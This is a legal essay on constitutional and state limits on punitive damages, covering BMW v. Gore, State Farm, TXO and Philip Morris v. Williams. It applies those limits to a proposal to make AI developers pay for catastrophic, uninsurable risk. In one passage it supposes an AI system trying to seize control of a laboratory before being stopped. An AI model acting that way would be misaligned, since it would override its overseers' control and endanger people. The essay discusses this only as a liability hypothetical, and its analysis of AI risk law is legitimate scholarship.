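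The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that $2 million was grossly excessive. It told judges to consider three guideposts:

- how reprehensible, or blameworthy, the defendant's conduct was;
- how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff;
- how the award compares with the civil penalties for similar misconduct.

All three guideposts favored BMW. The repainting had cost Gore money but had not made the car less safe. BMW's policy matched the strictest state disclosure law, and nobody showed that the company had lied or acted in bad faith. The award was 500 times Gore's loss and 35 times the combined loss of all 14 Alabama buyers. The maximum fine under Alabama's consumer protection statute was $2,000, and in other states it was mostly $5,000 to $10,000.

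One reason for the constitutional limit was fair notice. The Court held that people are entitled to know in advance what conduct a state will punish and how severe the punishment could be. A person who reads a statute with a $2,000 fine, for example, would not expect to owe $2 million.

The Court was also protecting other states. About 60% of the repainted cars had gone to states where failing to disclose the repainting was not an unfair trade practice. Alabama could protect its own car buyers, but it could not use a punitive award to make BMW change its lawful behavior elsewhere. The Court added that Congress could impose a national disclosure rule, but a single state could not.

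Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but wrote separately that Alabama's standards were so loose that they barely constrained the jury or the judges who reviewed its verdict. Jurors do not answer to voters as legislators do, and they do not work under the precedents and appeals that keep judges roughly consistent. If the legal standards do not restrain jurors either, the amount they award may be arbitrary.

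The case then went back to the Supreme Court of Alabama, which applied the guideposts and cut the punitive damages to $50,000 in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1997), according to *Update on punitive damages*. That award was still 12.5 times Gore's loss.

Breyer's opinion also considers the economists' case for large awards. He describes, in what he calls crude form, a rule under which a jury would estimate the total harm from the defendant's conduct and divide by the number of successful lawsuits it expected. This is essentially the Polinsky-Shavell multiplier, and Breyer cites Shavell for it. He thought such a theory might have restrained the jury and given the Supreme Court a reason to defer to the state courts, but the Alabama judges had not relied on one. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and David Souter joined his opinion, so in 1996 at least three justices seemed willing to consider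 a deterrence argument if a court did the calculation.

### State Farm and single digits

In 1981 Curtis Campbell tried to pass six vans on a two-lane highway in Utah. Todd Ospital, driving the other way, swerved to avoid him and died in a crash that permanently disabled another driver, Robert Slusher. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, could have settled both claims for $50,000, the limit of his policy. Instead, State Farm went to trial against the advice of one of its own investigators, and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. The jury found Campbell entirely at fault, and after a judgment of $185,849, State Farm's lawyer told the couple that they might want to put up for-sale signs.

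State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued it for fraud, bad faith and emotional distress. The trial judge reduced the jury's awards to $1 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages. The Utah Supreme Court restored the jury's punitive award of $145 million, which was 145 times the compensation.

By six votes to three, the justices reversed this decision in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy. Judges assessing blameworthiness, he wrote, should ask whether:

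- the harm was physical or only economic;
- the defendant recklessly disregarded other people's health or safety;
- the victim was financially vulnerable;
- the conduct was repeated;
- the harm came from malice or deceit, or was an accident.

State Farm's employees had altered records to make Campbell look less at fault, so some punishment was justified. But the Utah courts had also punished the company for 20 years of business practices across the country, most of them unrelated to claims like the Campbells'. Kennedy thought State Farm should be punished only for what it had done to the Campbells, not for being "an unsavory individual or business".

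Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent describes much worse conduct by the company. One adjuster testified that a manager told him to write in the file that Ospital had been speeding to see a pregnant girlfriend, who did not exist. Former employees described learning to target "the weakest of the herd", and a company lawyer had told the Utah staff to destroy old claims manuals. Ginsburg thought all this was part of the scheme that hurt the Campbells. If plaintiffs suing an AI developer offered evidence of a company-wide habit of skipping safety tests, the developer would presumably raise the same dispute by arguing that the evidence had nothing to do with the system that injured them.

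Kennedy again declined to set a fixed ratio, but he wrote that, in practice, few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio "to a significant degree" would satisfy due process. He pointed to the 4:1 figure from *Haslip* and to some 700 years of statutes that doubled, tripled or quadrupled damages. When compensation is substantial, the limit on punitive damages is "perhaps only equal to compensatory damages." He thought the Campbells' case probably justified a punitive award at or near $1 million.

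That suggestion of 1:1 depended partly on what the compensation was for. The Campbells had received $1 million for 18 months of emotional distress, much of it outrage and humiliation at their insurer's conduct. Kennedy thought this sum already contained some punishment. Compensation for burned buildings or hospital bills contains none, so a plaintiff with such losses from an AI system could argue that 1:1 is too strict. But Kennedy also suggested 1:1 in general terms, and a developer's lawyers would quote that sentence.

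The most relevant comparable penalty was a $10,000 fine for fraud. The Utah court had speculated that State Farm could also lose its business license or its profits, but based this on the same unrelated practices, so Kennedy gave that speculation no weight.

### What happened to the multiplier

One of the Utah court's reasons was that State Farm hid its methods so well that it would be punished in at most one case out of 50,000. An economist would take this as a reason for an award far larger than $145 million. With p at 1 in 50,000, the multiplier gives a ratio of 49,999:1, or about $50 billion in punitive damages on the Campbells' $1 million in compensation.

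The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the argument in a sentence, holding that how rarely State Farm would have to pay "had little to do with the actual harm sustained" by the Campbells. Breyer, O'Connor and Souter joined the opinion. Polinsky, one of the two economists behind the multiplier, had signed a brief asking the justices to reverse the award.

This is probably the most damaging passage for anyone who hopes to base an award on a small chance of catastrophe. If a court may not raise an award because the defendant usually escapes punishment, it is hard to see why it could raise one because the defendant would escape punishment in the worst case. The probability of 1 in 50,000 was poorly supported, and the Court might give a careful estimate more weight. But the Court objected that the argument did not concern harm to the plaintiffs, not that the estimate was poor.

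In 2004 the Utah Supreme Court set the punitive damages at a little over $9 million, nine times the compensation. Kennedy had suggested an amount about equal to the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear State Farm's appeal, so the award stood.

### Small harms, hidden harms and bedbugs

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Gore* that higher ratios may be justified where a particularly egregious act did little economic damage, where the injury was hard to detect, or where the harm was hard to value in money. *State Farm* repeats these exceptions. Without them, a company could keep committing egregious acts that each cause a small loss, with little risk of being sued. Ten times a $50 loss is only $500, too little for any lawyer to take the case.

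Six months after *State Farm*, the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the exception in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc*. Bedbugs had bitten Burl and Desiree Mathias, a brother and sister, at a Motel 6. According to Quimbee's *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc*, the motel had turned down an exterminator's 1998 offer to spray every room for a total of $500. The jury awarded each sibling $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of about 37:1.

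The motel argued that it should owe each plaintiff at most $20,000 in punitive damages, four times the compensation. Judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, upheld the full award. As Hotel Online reported, he did not think *State Farm* had set a single-digit rule, and he considered such a rule unreasonable. A small multiple of $5,000 would not punish the motel adequately or give guests a reason to sue, particularly when their lawyers would take 30% or more. The motel had also kept renting infested rooms and tried to pass off the bedbugs as ticks. Posner reasoned that it should pay more when caught, to make up for the times it was not.

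The last argument is a milder form of the multiplier argument that the Supreme Court had just rejected. A ratio of 37:1 would be right for deterrence if about one bitten guest in 38 sued. Posner explained the award differently. The $186,000 in punitive damages and $5,000 in compensation add up to $191,000, and the motel had 191 rooms, so he inferred that the jury had probably charged $1,000 a room. He called the amount arbitrary but not unreasonable.

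Inman's *Pricey lodging festers unsanitary conditions* (2004) reported Posner's point that refunding angry guests may have cost the motel less than closing for a thorough fumigation, so hiding the infestation may have been profitable. The defendant was worth $1.6 billion and had defended the case very stubbornly, making many frivolous arguments about evidence. Posner also thought the motel was lucky that the city had not revoked its license. Losing a license would cost a motel much more than a fine, which made the award look less extreme next to the available penalties.

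An AI near miss might resemble the bedbug case in some ways, for instance if the developer hid a known defect or turned down a cheap fix. But $100 million is a large loss, and someone who has lost millions doesn't need extra encouragement to sue. The exception permits high ratios mainly where the resulting sums are low. If an AI system tried to seize control of a laboratory and did only $10,000 of damage before someone stopped it, a 37:1 ratio would yield $370,000 in punitive damages.

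Plaintiffs could try to get around this by treating each person's loss separately. Suppose the $100 million of harm consisted of $1,000 losses to 100,000 people. Punitive damages of 37:1 on each of these small claims would total $3.7 billion. The argument is reasonable because the ratio test compares the award with the harm to the plaintiff. But if lawyers combine the claims in a class action, the plaintiffs no longer need large individual awards to make suing worthwhile, which was one of Posner's main reasons for allowing that ratio. The justices in *Gore* also compared the award with the combined losses of all 14 Alabama buyers, and judges might do the same with 100,000 plaintiffs.

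### Does the Constitution set a limit at all?

Three of the nine justices in *State Farm* would have let the $145 million stand. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution puts no limit on the size of punitive damages. Scalia had set out his reasons in *Haslip* and *Gore*. When the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, American juries already awarded punitive damages with almost no restriction on the amount, and he did not believe the amendment had abolished the practice without mentioning it. In his view, due process gives a defendant the chance to argue that an award is unreasonable but does not guarantee a reasonable one.

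Scalia also wrote that the guideposts "mark a road to nowhere", because a court can use them to reach any answer it likes. He found it odd that the majority in *Gore* accepted the jury's finding that BMW deserved punishment but substituted its own view of how much it deserved. By that logic, any dispute over whether the evidence supported a damages award could become a constitutional case.

Ginsburg said that a state legislature could reasonably limit punitive damages to a single-digit or 1:1 ratio, but she objected to the Supreme Court imposing those limits on the states. The Court would also be enforcing them almost alone, since the lower federal courts do not review state verdicts. She thought the flexible guideposts of *Gore* had begun to resemble "marching orders".

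Legal historians filed a brief for Gore citing large English awards. They valued one of these, a £1,000 award in 1763 for an illegal search, at $1.5 million in modern money. Breyer, who supported the majority, pointed out that they had assumed steady inflation of 3% a year since the eighteenth century. Using historical price data, he valued the award at between about $89,000 and $144,000. His estimate undercuts the claim that awards like Gore's were traditional, but it doesn't show that anyone in 1868 thought the Constitution forbade them.

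The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument about the specific numbers. The majority took 4:1 from one verdict and from old statutes that multiplied damages for particular offenses, and neither source justifies treating nine times the compensation as usually acceptable and 20 times as usually unacceptable. Fair notice is a stronger argument for limiting the ratio. A company cannot plan around a penalty that might be $2,000 or $2 million, and the mock-jury experiments suggest that the dollar amount is unpredictable. But a published formula would also give notice, even if it produced very large awards. Scholars have also criticized the emphasis on ratios, and one chapter on the case, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, is subtitled "The Misguided Legacy of Proportionality".

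None of the six justices in the *State Farm* majority is still on the Court. Their successors could abandon the limit, especially those who distrust substantive due process, but a developer deciding this year whether to release a model would be unwise to assume they will.

### How lower courts use the ratio

Many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so its courts' rulings matter a good deal here. In *Simon v. San Paolo* (2005), the California Supreme Court treated ratios significantly above nine or ten to one as suspect without special justification, and cut a $1.7 million punitive award to $50,000, ten times the $5,000 in compensation. In *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), an employee had won about $1.9 million in compensation and $15 million in punitive damages. The court reduced the punitive damages to a 1:1 ratio, citing the size of the compensation and the employer's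 relatively low blameworthiness.

Other courts have allowed ratios above 1:1 on much larger sums. In *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), women blamed the company's talcum powder for their ovarian cancer. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld about $716 million in punitive damages against the parent company on $125 million of compensation, a ratio of 5.7:1, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in June 2021. In September 2025, the federal appeals court in New York upheld $65 million in punitive damages on $18.3 million of compensation in E. Jean Carroll's defamation suit against Donald Trump, a ratio of about 3.6:1.

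Horvitz & Levy's *Ventura County jury awards $1 million in punitive damages* (2025) reports that a California jury gave two hotel guests $1 million in compensation for bedbug bites and another $1 million in punitive damages. This 1:1 ratio is far below the 37:1 that Posner upheld, but the punitive damages are more than twice what the Mathiases received between them. The award is weak evidence of what the law now permits, because it was a jury's verdict and not a judge's ruling on the ratio. It does show that a jury that awards more compensation can also award more punitive damages without raising the ratio.

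The talc case is probably the closest of these to the running example. The compensation slightly exceeded $100 million, the harm was physical, and the court found the company's conduct highly blameworthy. An AI developer that ignored its own safety team might face a similar ratio. A developer that had merely been unlucky would have a strong argument for a 1:1 ratio, or for no punitive damages.

### The ratio in the running example

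If compensation is $100 million, a 9:1 ratio allows $900 million in punitive damages and a 1:1 ratio allows $100 million. The table compares those amounts with the amount needed for deterrence.

| Risk the award has to cover | Punitive damages needed | Share allowed at 9:1 | Share allowed at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, small harm certain | $1 billion | 90% | 10% |
| A million deaths, small harm had a 1-in-10 chance | $10 billion | 9% | 1% |
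| A million deaths and extinction, small harm certain | $81 billion | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| A million deaths and extinction, small harm had a 1-in-10 chance | $810 billion | 0.11% | 0.012% |

If the small harm was certain and extinction is left out, a court that allowed 9:1 would come close to the right award, and the constitutional limit would be only a minor obstacle to Weil's proposal. With extinction included, the right award is $81 billion, and even the Missouri court's 5.7:1 would allow only $570 million. Posner's 37:1 would allow about $3.7 billion, if any court would apply it to a loss this large.

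The rule against punishing conduct in other states could lower the figure further. A developer that built and released its system in California would be punished for what it did there, whereas BMW in *Gore* had sold most of the cars lawfully in other states. But the U.S. Supreme Court also wrote that an award must rest on the state's interest in protecting its own consumers and economy. California has about 39 million people, so a 1-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to 39 expected deaths, or $390 million, compared with $80 billion for the whole world. A defense lawyer would surely argue that a California court may count only the $390 million.

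The limit also changes what a developer gains from being careful. Under Weil's formula, halving the chance of extinction would save the developer $40 billion. Under a 9:1 limit it would save nothing, because the formula would still produce an award of $41 billion and the developer would still pay the maximum of $900 million. The developer would have to eliminate almost 99% of the expected uninsurable harm before its punitive damages fell at all. But halving the ordinary harm would save it $50 million in compensation and $450 million in punitive damages. The developer would therefore spend its safety budget on preventing ordinary accidents, whether or not those precautions also reduced the risk of catastrophe.

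## May a court punish a developer for a catastrophe that did not happen?

In the running example, a 9:1 limit allows only $900 million in punitive damages because judges compare the award with the $100 million of actual harm. If they compared the award with the harm the AI system could have done, the same limit would allow much more. The Supreme Court upheld an award partly on that basis in 1993. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, which would include almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe.

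### The gas royalties

The U.S. Supreme Court case *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) arose from a dispute over a gas field in West Virginia. TXO, a large energy company, had agreed to develop the field and pay royalties to Alliance Resources, which held the rights. TXO then bought a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever interest the signer has in a property, from someone who had no interest to transfer. Although TXO knew Alliance's title was good, it used the deed to cast doubt on that title and try to negotiate lower royalties.

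The scheme failed, so Alliance's actual damages were only the $19,000 it had spent defending its title. The jury added $10 million in punitive damages. TXO, the company behind the scheme, had done similar things elsewhere in the country.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three of the nine justices, considered the potential harm as well as the $19,000 in actual harm. If TXO had succeeded, Alliance would have lost royalties worth perhaps $5 million to $8.3 million. The $10 million award was 526 times the actual harm but at most twice that potential harm. Stevens would have upheld it even if the potential loss was only $1 million, a ratio of 10:1. He used an example from a West Virginia case, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. Limiting punitive damages to a few multiples of $10 would be absurd, given the harm he could have caused.

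The gunman is a near miss in Weil's sense, and Stevens's reasoning supports a large award against him, but that reasoning had only three votes. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted to uphold the award because the jury seemed to have acted from a rational concern for punishment and deterrence, not from bias. Justices Antonin Scalia and Thomas saw no constitutional limit on the amount. Three years later, however, a majority in *Gore* adopted the comparison with potential harm, which is now part of the ratio guidepost.

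Unlike an AI developer, TXO was trying to cause the loss. The plaintiff, Alliance, was also the party that would have suffered it. But Stevens wrote that a court could consider "the possible harm to other victims" if similar conduct went undeterred, which is probably the phrase in the case most useful to Weil. Fourteen years later, a majority of the Court read the case more narrowly.

### The other smokers

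Jesse Williams died from smoking Marlboros heavily. His widow, Mayola, sued the manufacturer, Philip Morris, for negligence and deceit. The jury found that the company had knowingly led him to believe smoking was safe, and for the deceit it awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, roughly 97 times as much.

The lawyer for Jesse Williams's widow asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over 40 years. He said cigarettes would kill ten of every hundred smokers, and that Philip Morris's Marlboro brand had a third of the market. The company asked the judge to instruct the jury not to punish it for harm to those other people, who could bring their own lawsuits, but the judge refused.

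By five votes to four, the justices sent the case back to Oregon in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring "strangers to the litigation". He gave three reasons:

- The defendant has no chance to answer the absent victims' claims. Philip Morris might have shown, for instance, that a particular smoker knew the danger.
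- The jury would have to guess how many victims there were, how badly they were hurt and in what circumstances.
- The Court could find no authority for punishing a defendant in this way.

The jury may still consider harm to others when it decides how blameworthy the conduct was. Breyer added that a lawyer may argue that conduct that hurt no one else "nonetheless posed a grave risk to the public". An injured plaintiff could therefore tell a jury that an AI release might have killed everyone, but the jury may not increase the damages to punish the developer for those deaths.

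The Oregon Supreme Court had doubted that jurors could consider harm to others without punishing the defendant for it. Stevens, now in dissent, agreed: "This nuance eludes me." If a jury raises an award because the defendant endangered many people, he reasoned, it is punishing the defendant for endangering them. The distinction does seem psychologically thin, but it matters a great deal legally because a judge must protect against jurors confusing the two if the defendant asks and the risk of confusion is significant.

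Weil's formula directly conflicts with this rule. A judge who instructed jurors to apply the formula would be telling them to make the developer pay for deaths outside the case.

### Does *Williams* cover harm that never happened?

In *Williams*, Breyer accepted that a court may compare an award with the harm the defendant could have caused, but he wrote that earlier cases had meant "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". He quoted *State Farm* with the words "to the plaintiff" in italics, and cited *TXO* as using the same kind of comparison. He did not mention Stevens's phrase about other victims.

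The majority in *Gore* had observed that BMW's policy threatened neither Gore nor "any other BMW purchaser" with additional potential harm, which suggests that a threat to other purchasers might have counted. Breyer concluded that *Gore* appeared to have left the question of harm to others open.

A plaintiff's lawyer could argue that the question is still partly open. *Williams* was about whether a jury may punish for injuries to real people who were not in court, and the U.S. Supreme Court stated its rule in terms of injury that a defendant "inflicts". A developer whose AI system could have killed eight billion people but didn't has inflicted no injury on them. On this view, the passage about potential harm is dictum, a comment that was not needed to decide the case and does not strictly bind later courts.

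The argument is respectable but unlikely to persuade many trial judges. The majority relied partly on the passage in finding that no authority supported the widow. It would also be odd for the Constitution to forbid punishing Philip Morris for the deaths of other smokers while allowing a court to punish a developer for potential harm to people who were not hurt.

### How later courts count potential harm

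Courts do consider potential harm to the plaintiff, and this can lead them to uphold an award they might otherwise find excessive. In *Trinity Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Tower Insurance* (2003), an insurer had refused in bad faith to cover a car accident. The church's own damages were $17,570, and the jury awarded $3.5 million in punitive damages, about 199 times as much. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also considered the $490,000 the church could have owed without coverage, which reduced the ratio to about 7 to 1, and upheld the award.

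The California Supreme Court was stricter in *Simon v. San Paolo*. Simon had hoped to buy an office building for $400,000 less than it was worth. If that lost bargain had counted as harm, the ratio of the $1.7 million punitive award to the harm would have been about 4:1 instead of 340:1. The court agreed that potential harm can count in some cases, but it did not count Simon's lost bargain because he never had an enforceable right to buy the building.

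California's standard jury instruction on punitive damages now lets jurors consider potential harm to the plaintiff that the defendant "knew was likely to occur". That wording excludes harm to everyone else and seems to exclude a one-in-a-million chance of harming the plaintiff.

Courts have also enforced the rule against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. *White v. Ford Motor Co.* (2007) involved a small boy killed by a truck whose parking brake failed. The Ninth Circuit threw out the $52 million punitive award because the jury might have punished Ford for injuries to other people. Mayola Williams, however, kept her award against Philip Morris. The Oregon Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 2008 because the company's proposed jury instruction had misstated state law on other points, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's next appeal without deciding it.

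Risk to the public can still raise an award through the blameworthiness guidepost. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris* (2011), a California appeals court upheld $13.8 million in punitive damages for a smoker awarded $850,000 in compensation, a ratio of about 16:1, partly because the company's deceit was so extensive. Even at that ratio, which would be high for $100 million in compensation, the developer in the running example would owe $1.6 billion in punitive damages, or 2% of what deterrence requires.

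### Three ways to count the harm

Suppose the $100 million of harm in the running example fell on 1,000 plaintiffs, who lost $100,000 each. A court could count only those losses, add the harm the plaintiffs might have suffered, or add the harm everyone might have suffered.

The court would also have to decide what to do about probability. Each plaintiff's death would be a $10 million loss, so 1,000 deaths come to $10 billion at full size. But extinction had a 1-in-a-million chance, which makes the expected loss about $10 a person, or $10,000 for all the plaintiffs together. (The other catastrophe, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, adds about $125 if its victims are a random sample of humanity.)

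| Harm the court counts | Most it could allow at 9:1, potential harm at full size | Most it could allow at 9:1, potential harm multiplied by its chance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm only | $900 million | $900 million |
| Actual harm plus potential harm to the plaintiffs | $91 billion | $900 million |
| Actual harm plus potential harm to everyone | No practical limit | $730 billion |

If the court multiplies potential harm by its probability, counting the potential harm to the plaintiffs makes no visible difference. The proposal then works only if the court counts harm to everyone. That total is $81.1 billion, so an $81 billion award would satisfy even a 1:1 limit. The two figures nearly match because Weil sets the award equal to the expected harm.

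A court could reach $81 billion by counting harm to the plaintiffs alone only if it treated a 1-in-a-million chance of death as a death. The maximum award would then depend on how many people sued. If 100 plaintiffs had lost $1 million each, the ceiling would fall from $91 billion to $9.9 billion, even though the release was just as dangerous. Neither a court nor an economist would have much reason to accept this method.

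If the small harm had only a 1-in-10 chance of happening, deterrence would require $810 billion, slightly more than a court could award even if it counted harm to everyone.

If a California court counted only the risk to Californians, the most it could allow at 9:1 would be roughly $4.5 billion.

### How likely does a potential harm have to be?

Stevens asked how much Alliance would have lost if TXO's plan had worked, and did not multiply that loss by the plan's chance of success. This makes sense for a deliberate fraud. The gunman who fires into a crowd may not want to kill anybody in particular, but he has a good chance of killing someone.

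Counting the full potential harm, without discounting it for probability, gives absurd results when the chance of that harm is one in a million. The deaths of eight billion people at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the yearly output of the world economy, so the ratio of punitive damages to potential harm would no longer limit the award at all. A developer whose release carried a 1-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would also face the same ceiling as one whose release carried a 50% chance.

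Multiplying is the sensible alternative, and Weil does it himself in the drug trial, but courts could more simply ignore remote harms. In *Haslip*, the justices approved Alabama's practice of comparing an award with the harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and California's instruction uses similar language. A 1-in-a-million outcome is not likely, so a judge who applied those words literally would count no potential catastrophe in the running example, even if the law allowed the judge to consider harm to outsiders.

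Requiring that the potential harm be "likely" is probably a mistake as a matter of policy, because a small chance of a very large loss can be worse than a large chance of a small one. People buy fire insurance on that basis. The requirement works well enough in fraud cases, where the potential harm is a few million dollars, but badly for extinction. A court could decide to count unlikely harm when the potential loss is large enough, but it would be making new law.

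Plaintiffs would also have to put a value on the potential harm, and tort law leaves out what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives sue for what they lost, and the dead person's estate sues for losses before death, such as hospital bills. Weil pointed out on AXRP that a quick and painless extinction would leave no relatives and no hospital bills, so the compensation would be zero. He doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would reach that result, and a state legislature could fix the problem by statute.

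### Would a statute solve the notice problem?

One of the Court's objections to very large awards is that defendants have no warning of them. A state legislature could provide that warning by announcing, before any accident, that developers will owe punitive damages for uninsurable risks and how courts will calculate them. Weil observed in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that judges cannot credibly do this because they can only decide cases as they arise.

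On AXRP he suggested that such a statute "might accomplish a lot of the due process notice function". *TXO* offers some support. Even without a statute, four justices rejected the company's complaint that nobody had warned it the jury might rely on potential harm.

A statute would give a developer much better notice than BMW had in BMW v. Gore. But unless the statute also said who estimates the risk and when, the developer would know the formula but not the severity of the penalty, because its estimate of the chance of extinction might differ from a jury's by a factor of a thousand.

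Fair notice is also only one of the Court's concerns. A statute could not by itself give a defendant the chance to contest absent victims' claims. If *Williams* bars a jury from punishing a defendant for potential harm to outsiders, a legislature cannot authorize the jury to do so, because the Due Process Clause binds legislatures too. The statute would have more effect on the other guideposts, since judges might defer more to a figure endorsed by elected legislators than to one chosen by a jury.

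### Damages on behalf of society

Before *Williams*, Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, offered a different justification for large awards. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, Sharkey (2003) argued that part of what courts call punitive damages is compensation for harm to society beyond the plaintiff. Courts justify the awards by their public benefits, but the money usually goes to one private plaintiff, a mismatch Sharkey was trying to fix (Truth on the Market, *‘Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,’ by Catherine M. Sharkey*).

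Sharkey would separate punishment from compensation for society. The compensation would cover harm to identifiable people who are not in court, as well as harm too diffuse to assign to anybody. The award would make the defendant bear the full cost of its conduct, as the economists want, and need not depend on how wicked that conduct was. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021) suggests that this change would have far-reaching implications for the constitutional limits on large awards.

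A lawyer for the victims of an AI near miss could use the theory to get around *Williams*, because Breyer's rule is about punishment. The lawyer could argue that if the $81 billion is compensation for endangering the public, nobody is punishing the developer for injuries to outsiders. The award's purpose is deterrence, which the Court has long recognized as a legitimate state interest.

The theory is weaker here because people who survived an extinction risk they never heard about have no injury or expenses, unlike smokers who died. Sharkey's category of diffuse harm would have to include exposure to risk. Some people would accept this because they think imposing a 1-in-a-million chance of death on someone wrongs that person even if they survive, but American tort law generally requires an actual injury.

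Calling the award compensation may also make the constitutional problem worse. Stevens would have upheld the award against Philip Morris as punishment, but he warned in his dissent that compensating people outside the lawsuit for their injuries might well take the defendant's property without due process. A state court that adopted Sharkey's theory would therefore risk losing the support of the justices most sympathetic to large awards.

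### Who can answer for people who are not in court?

Breyer's concern that a defendant would be unable to respond applies less to extinction than to smoking. Philip Morris's liability to another smoker might have depended on what that smoker knew about the danger. A developer's defense to an extinction claim does not depend on facts about any particular person. The developer could call experts at trial to testify that the system could not have caused extinction, or that the chance was a thousand times smaller than the plaintiffs claim.

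Duplicate punishment is also a manageable problem. Philip Morris worried that it would pay for other smokers' injuries in one case and again when those smokers sued. Extinction would leave no one to bring later suits, but several juries could still punish the developer for the same risk beforehand. If ten groups of plaintiffs sued separately and each jury awarded the full $81 billion, the developer would owe $810 billion. Weil's formula avoids this by giving each plaintiff a share in proportion to her loss.

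Dividing punitive damages by each group of plaintiffs' share of the harm avoids duplicate punishment only if juries use the total expected harm rather than the harm so far. Suppose a system does $100 million of harm in one incident and another $100 million a year later. The first jury finds that its plaintiffs suffered all the harm so far and awards the full $81 billion. The second finds that its plaintiffs suffered half of the $200 million total and awards $40.5 billion. The developer owes $121.5 billion for a risk valued at $81 billion. A court could correct this by crediting the earlier award, but courts in different states have no dependable way to coordinate.

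The danger of speculation is harder to answer. Breyer asked how many absent victims there were and how badly they were hurt. Both questions are easy to answer for extinction, but its probability is hard to estimate. If the guesswork about other Oregon smokers troubled the majority in 2007, the guesswork here would presumably trouble them more, because Oregon at least had records of actual deaths.

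*Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* (Colby, 2008) makes the more fundamental objection that punitive damages are punishment for the private wrong done to the plaintiff. Colby thinks the Court's reasoning was poor but its result was right. In his view, a state that wants to punish a wrong against the public should use criminal law, which gives defendants stronger protections, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A plaintiff who lost $100,000 because an AI system deceived her could then demand that the developer be punished for the deception, but not for endangering humanity.

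Weil also compares his proposal with criminal law. On AXRP he gave the example of attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than assault even if the victim's injuries are the same. This shows that the law sometimes punishes harm that did not happen. But attempted murder requires intent to kill. Reckless endangerment, the crime of knowingly exposing people to serious danger, is closer to what a careless AI developer does, and it is usually a minor offense. Neither example shows that a civil jury may impose such a penalty, so Colby could accept both.

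### What Weil thinks of his chances

Weil told AXRP that the legal changes his proposal needs were "not totally insuperable" but pretty unlikely to come about through the ordinary development of case law. State courts would have to abandon the requirement of malice or recklessness, and the U.S. Supreme Court would have to accept that doing so is consistent with due process. He noted that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell either, even though both are much more prestigious than he is.

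In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from injuries that did not occur. He is right about the calculation, but *TXO* comes closer to a precedent than he allows, since Stevens decided that an award was not too large by relying on an injury that did not occur. Weil also thinks judges could not easily drop the malice requirement for AI developers alone. They would have to drop it for careless drivers and hospitals as well, which would be a much bigger change to the law.

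Weil would still like plaintiffs to try. A victory in one state would be valuable, and a well-publicized defeat might persuade a legislature to act. Law review articles give lawyers something to cite, and his is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, according to Ramakrishnan.

His pessimism seems justified. Plaintiffs in the next few years should probably present the evidence of catastrophic risk to show how blameworthy the developer was, which *Williams* expressly permits, and argue for a ratio near the top of the range. They could also ask the trial judge to count potential harm to everyone, to preserve the point for appeal. But a developer estimating what it might owe today should expect a court to start from the $100 million of actual harm.

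## What do statutes and state law allow before the Constitution is reached?

State law restricts punitive damages before a court considers whether an award is constitutional. The plaintiff must prove something worse than carelessness, and many states cap the amount by statute. In the running example, Virginia's cap would limit punitive damages to $350,000, while a 9:1 constitutional limit would allow $900 million.

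### What the plaintiff has to prove

California's *Civil Code section 3294* requires a plaintiff seeking punitive damages to prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the one for compensation. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* defines clear and convincing evidence as enough to produce "a firm belief or conviction".

In California, a defendant acts with malice if it intends to injure the plaintiff, or if it does something despicable with "a willful and conscious disregard" for other people's rights or safety. AI companies rarely want to hurt anyone, so plaintiffs will mostly rely on conscious disregard. Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a standard jury instruction with notes, quotes a 1994 ruling that disregard alone is not enough and the conduct must also be despicable. Fraud may be an easier route to punitive damages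 in some cases. It includes deliberately concealing a material fact in order to injure someone or deprive them of property, so a developer that hid a failed safety test from its customers might meet the definition.

In California, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified it, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as someone with real discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. A manager in charge of eight convenience stores qualified. Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018) still calls this a fairly high bar. It discusses *City of Modesto v. Dow*, a pollution case in which an appeals court threw out the punitive damages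 after a jury had awarded $75 million.

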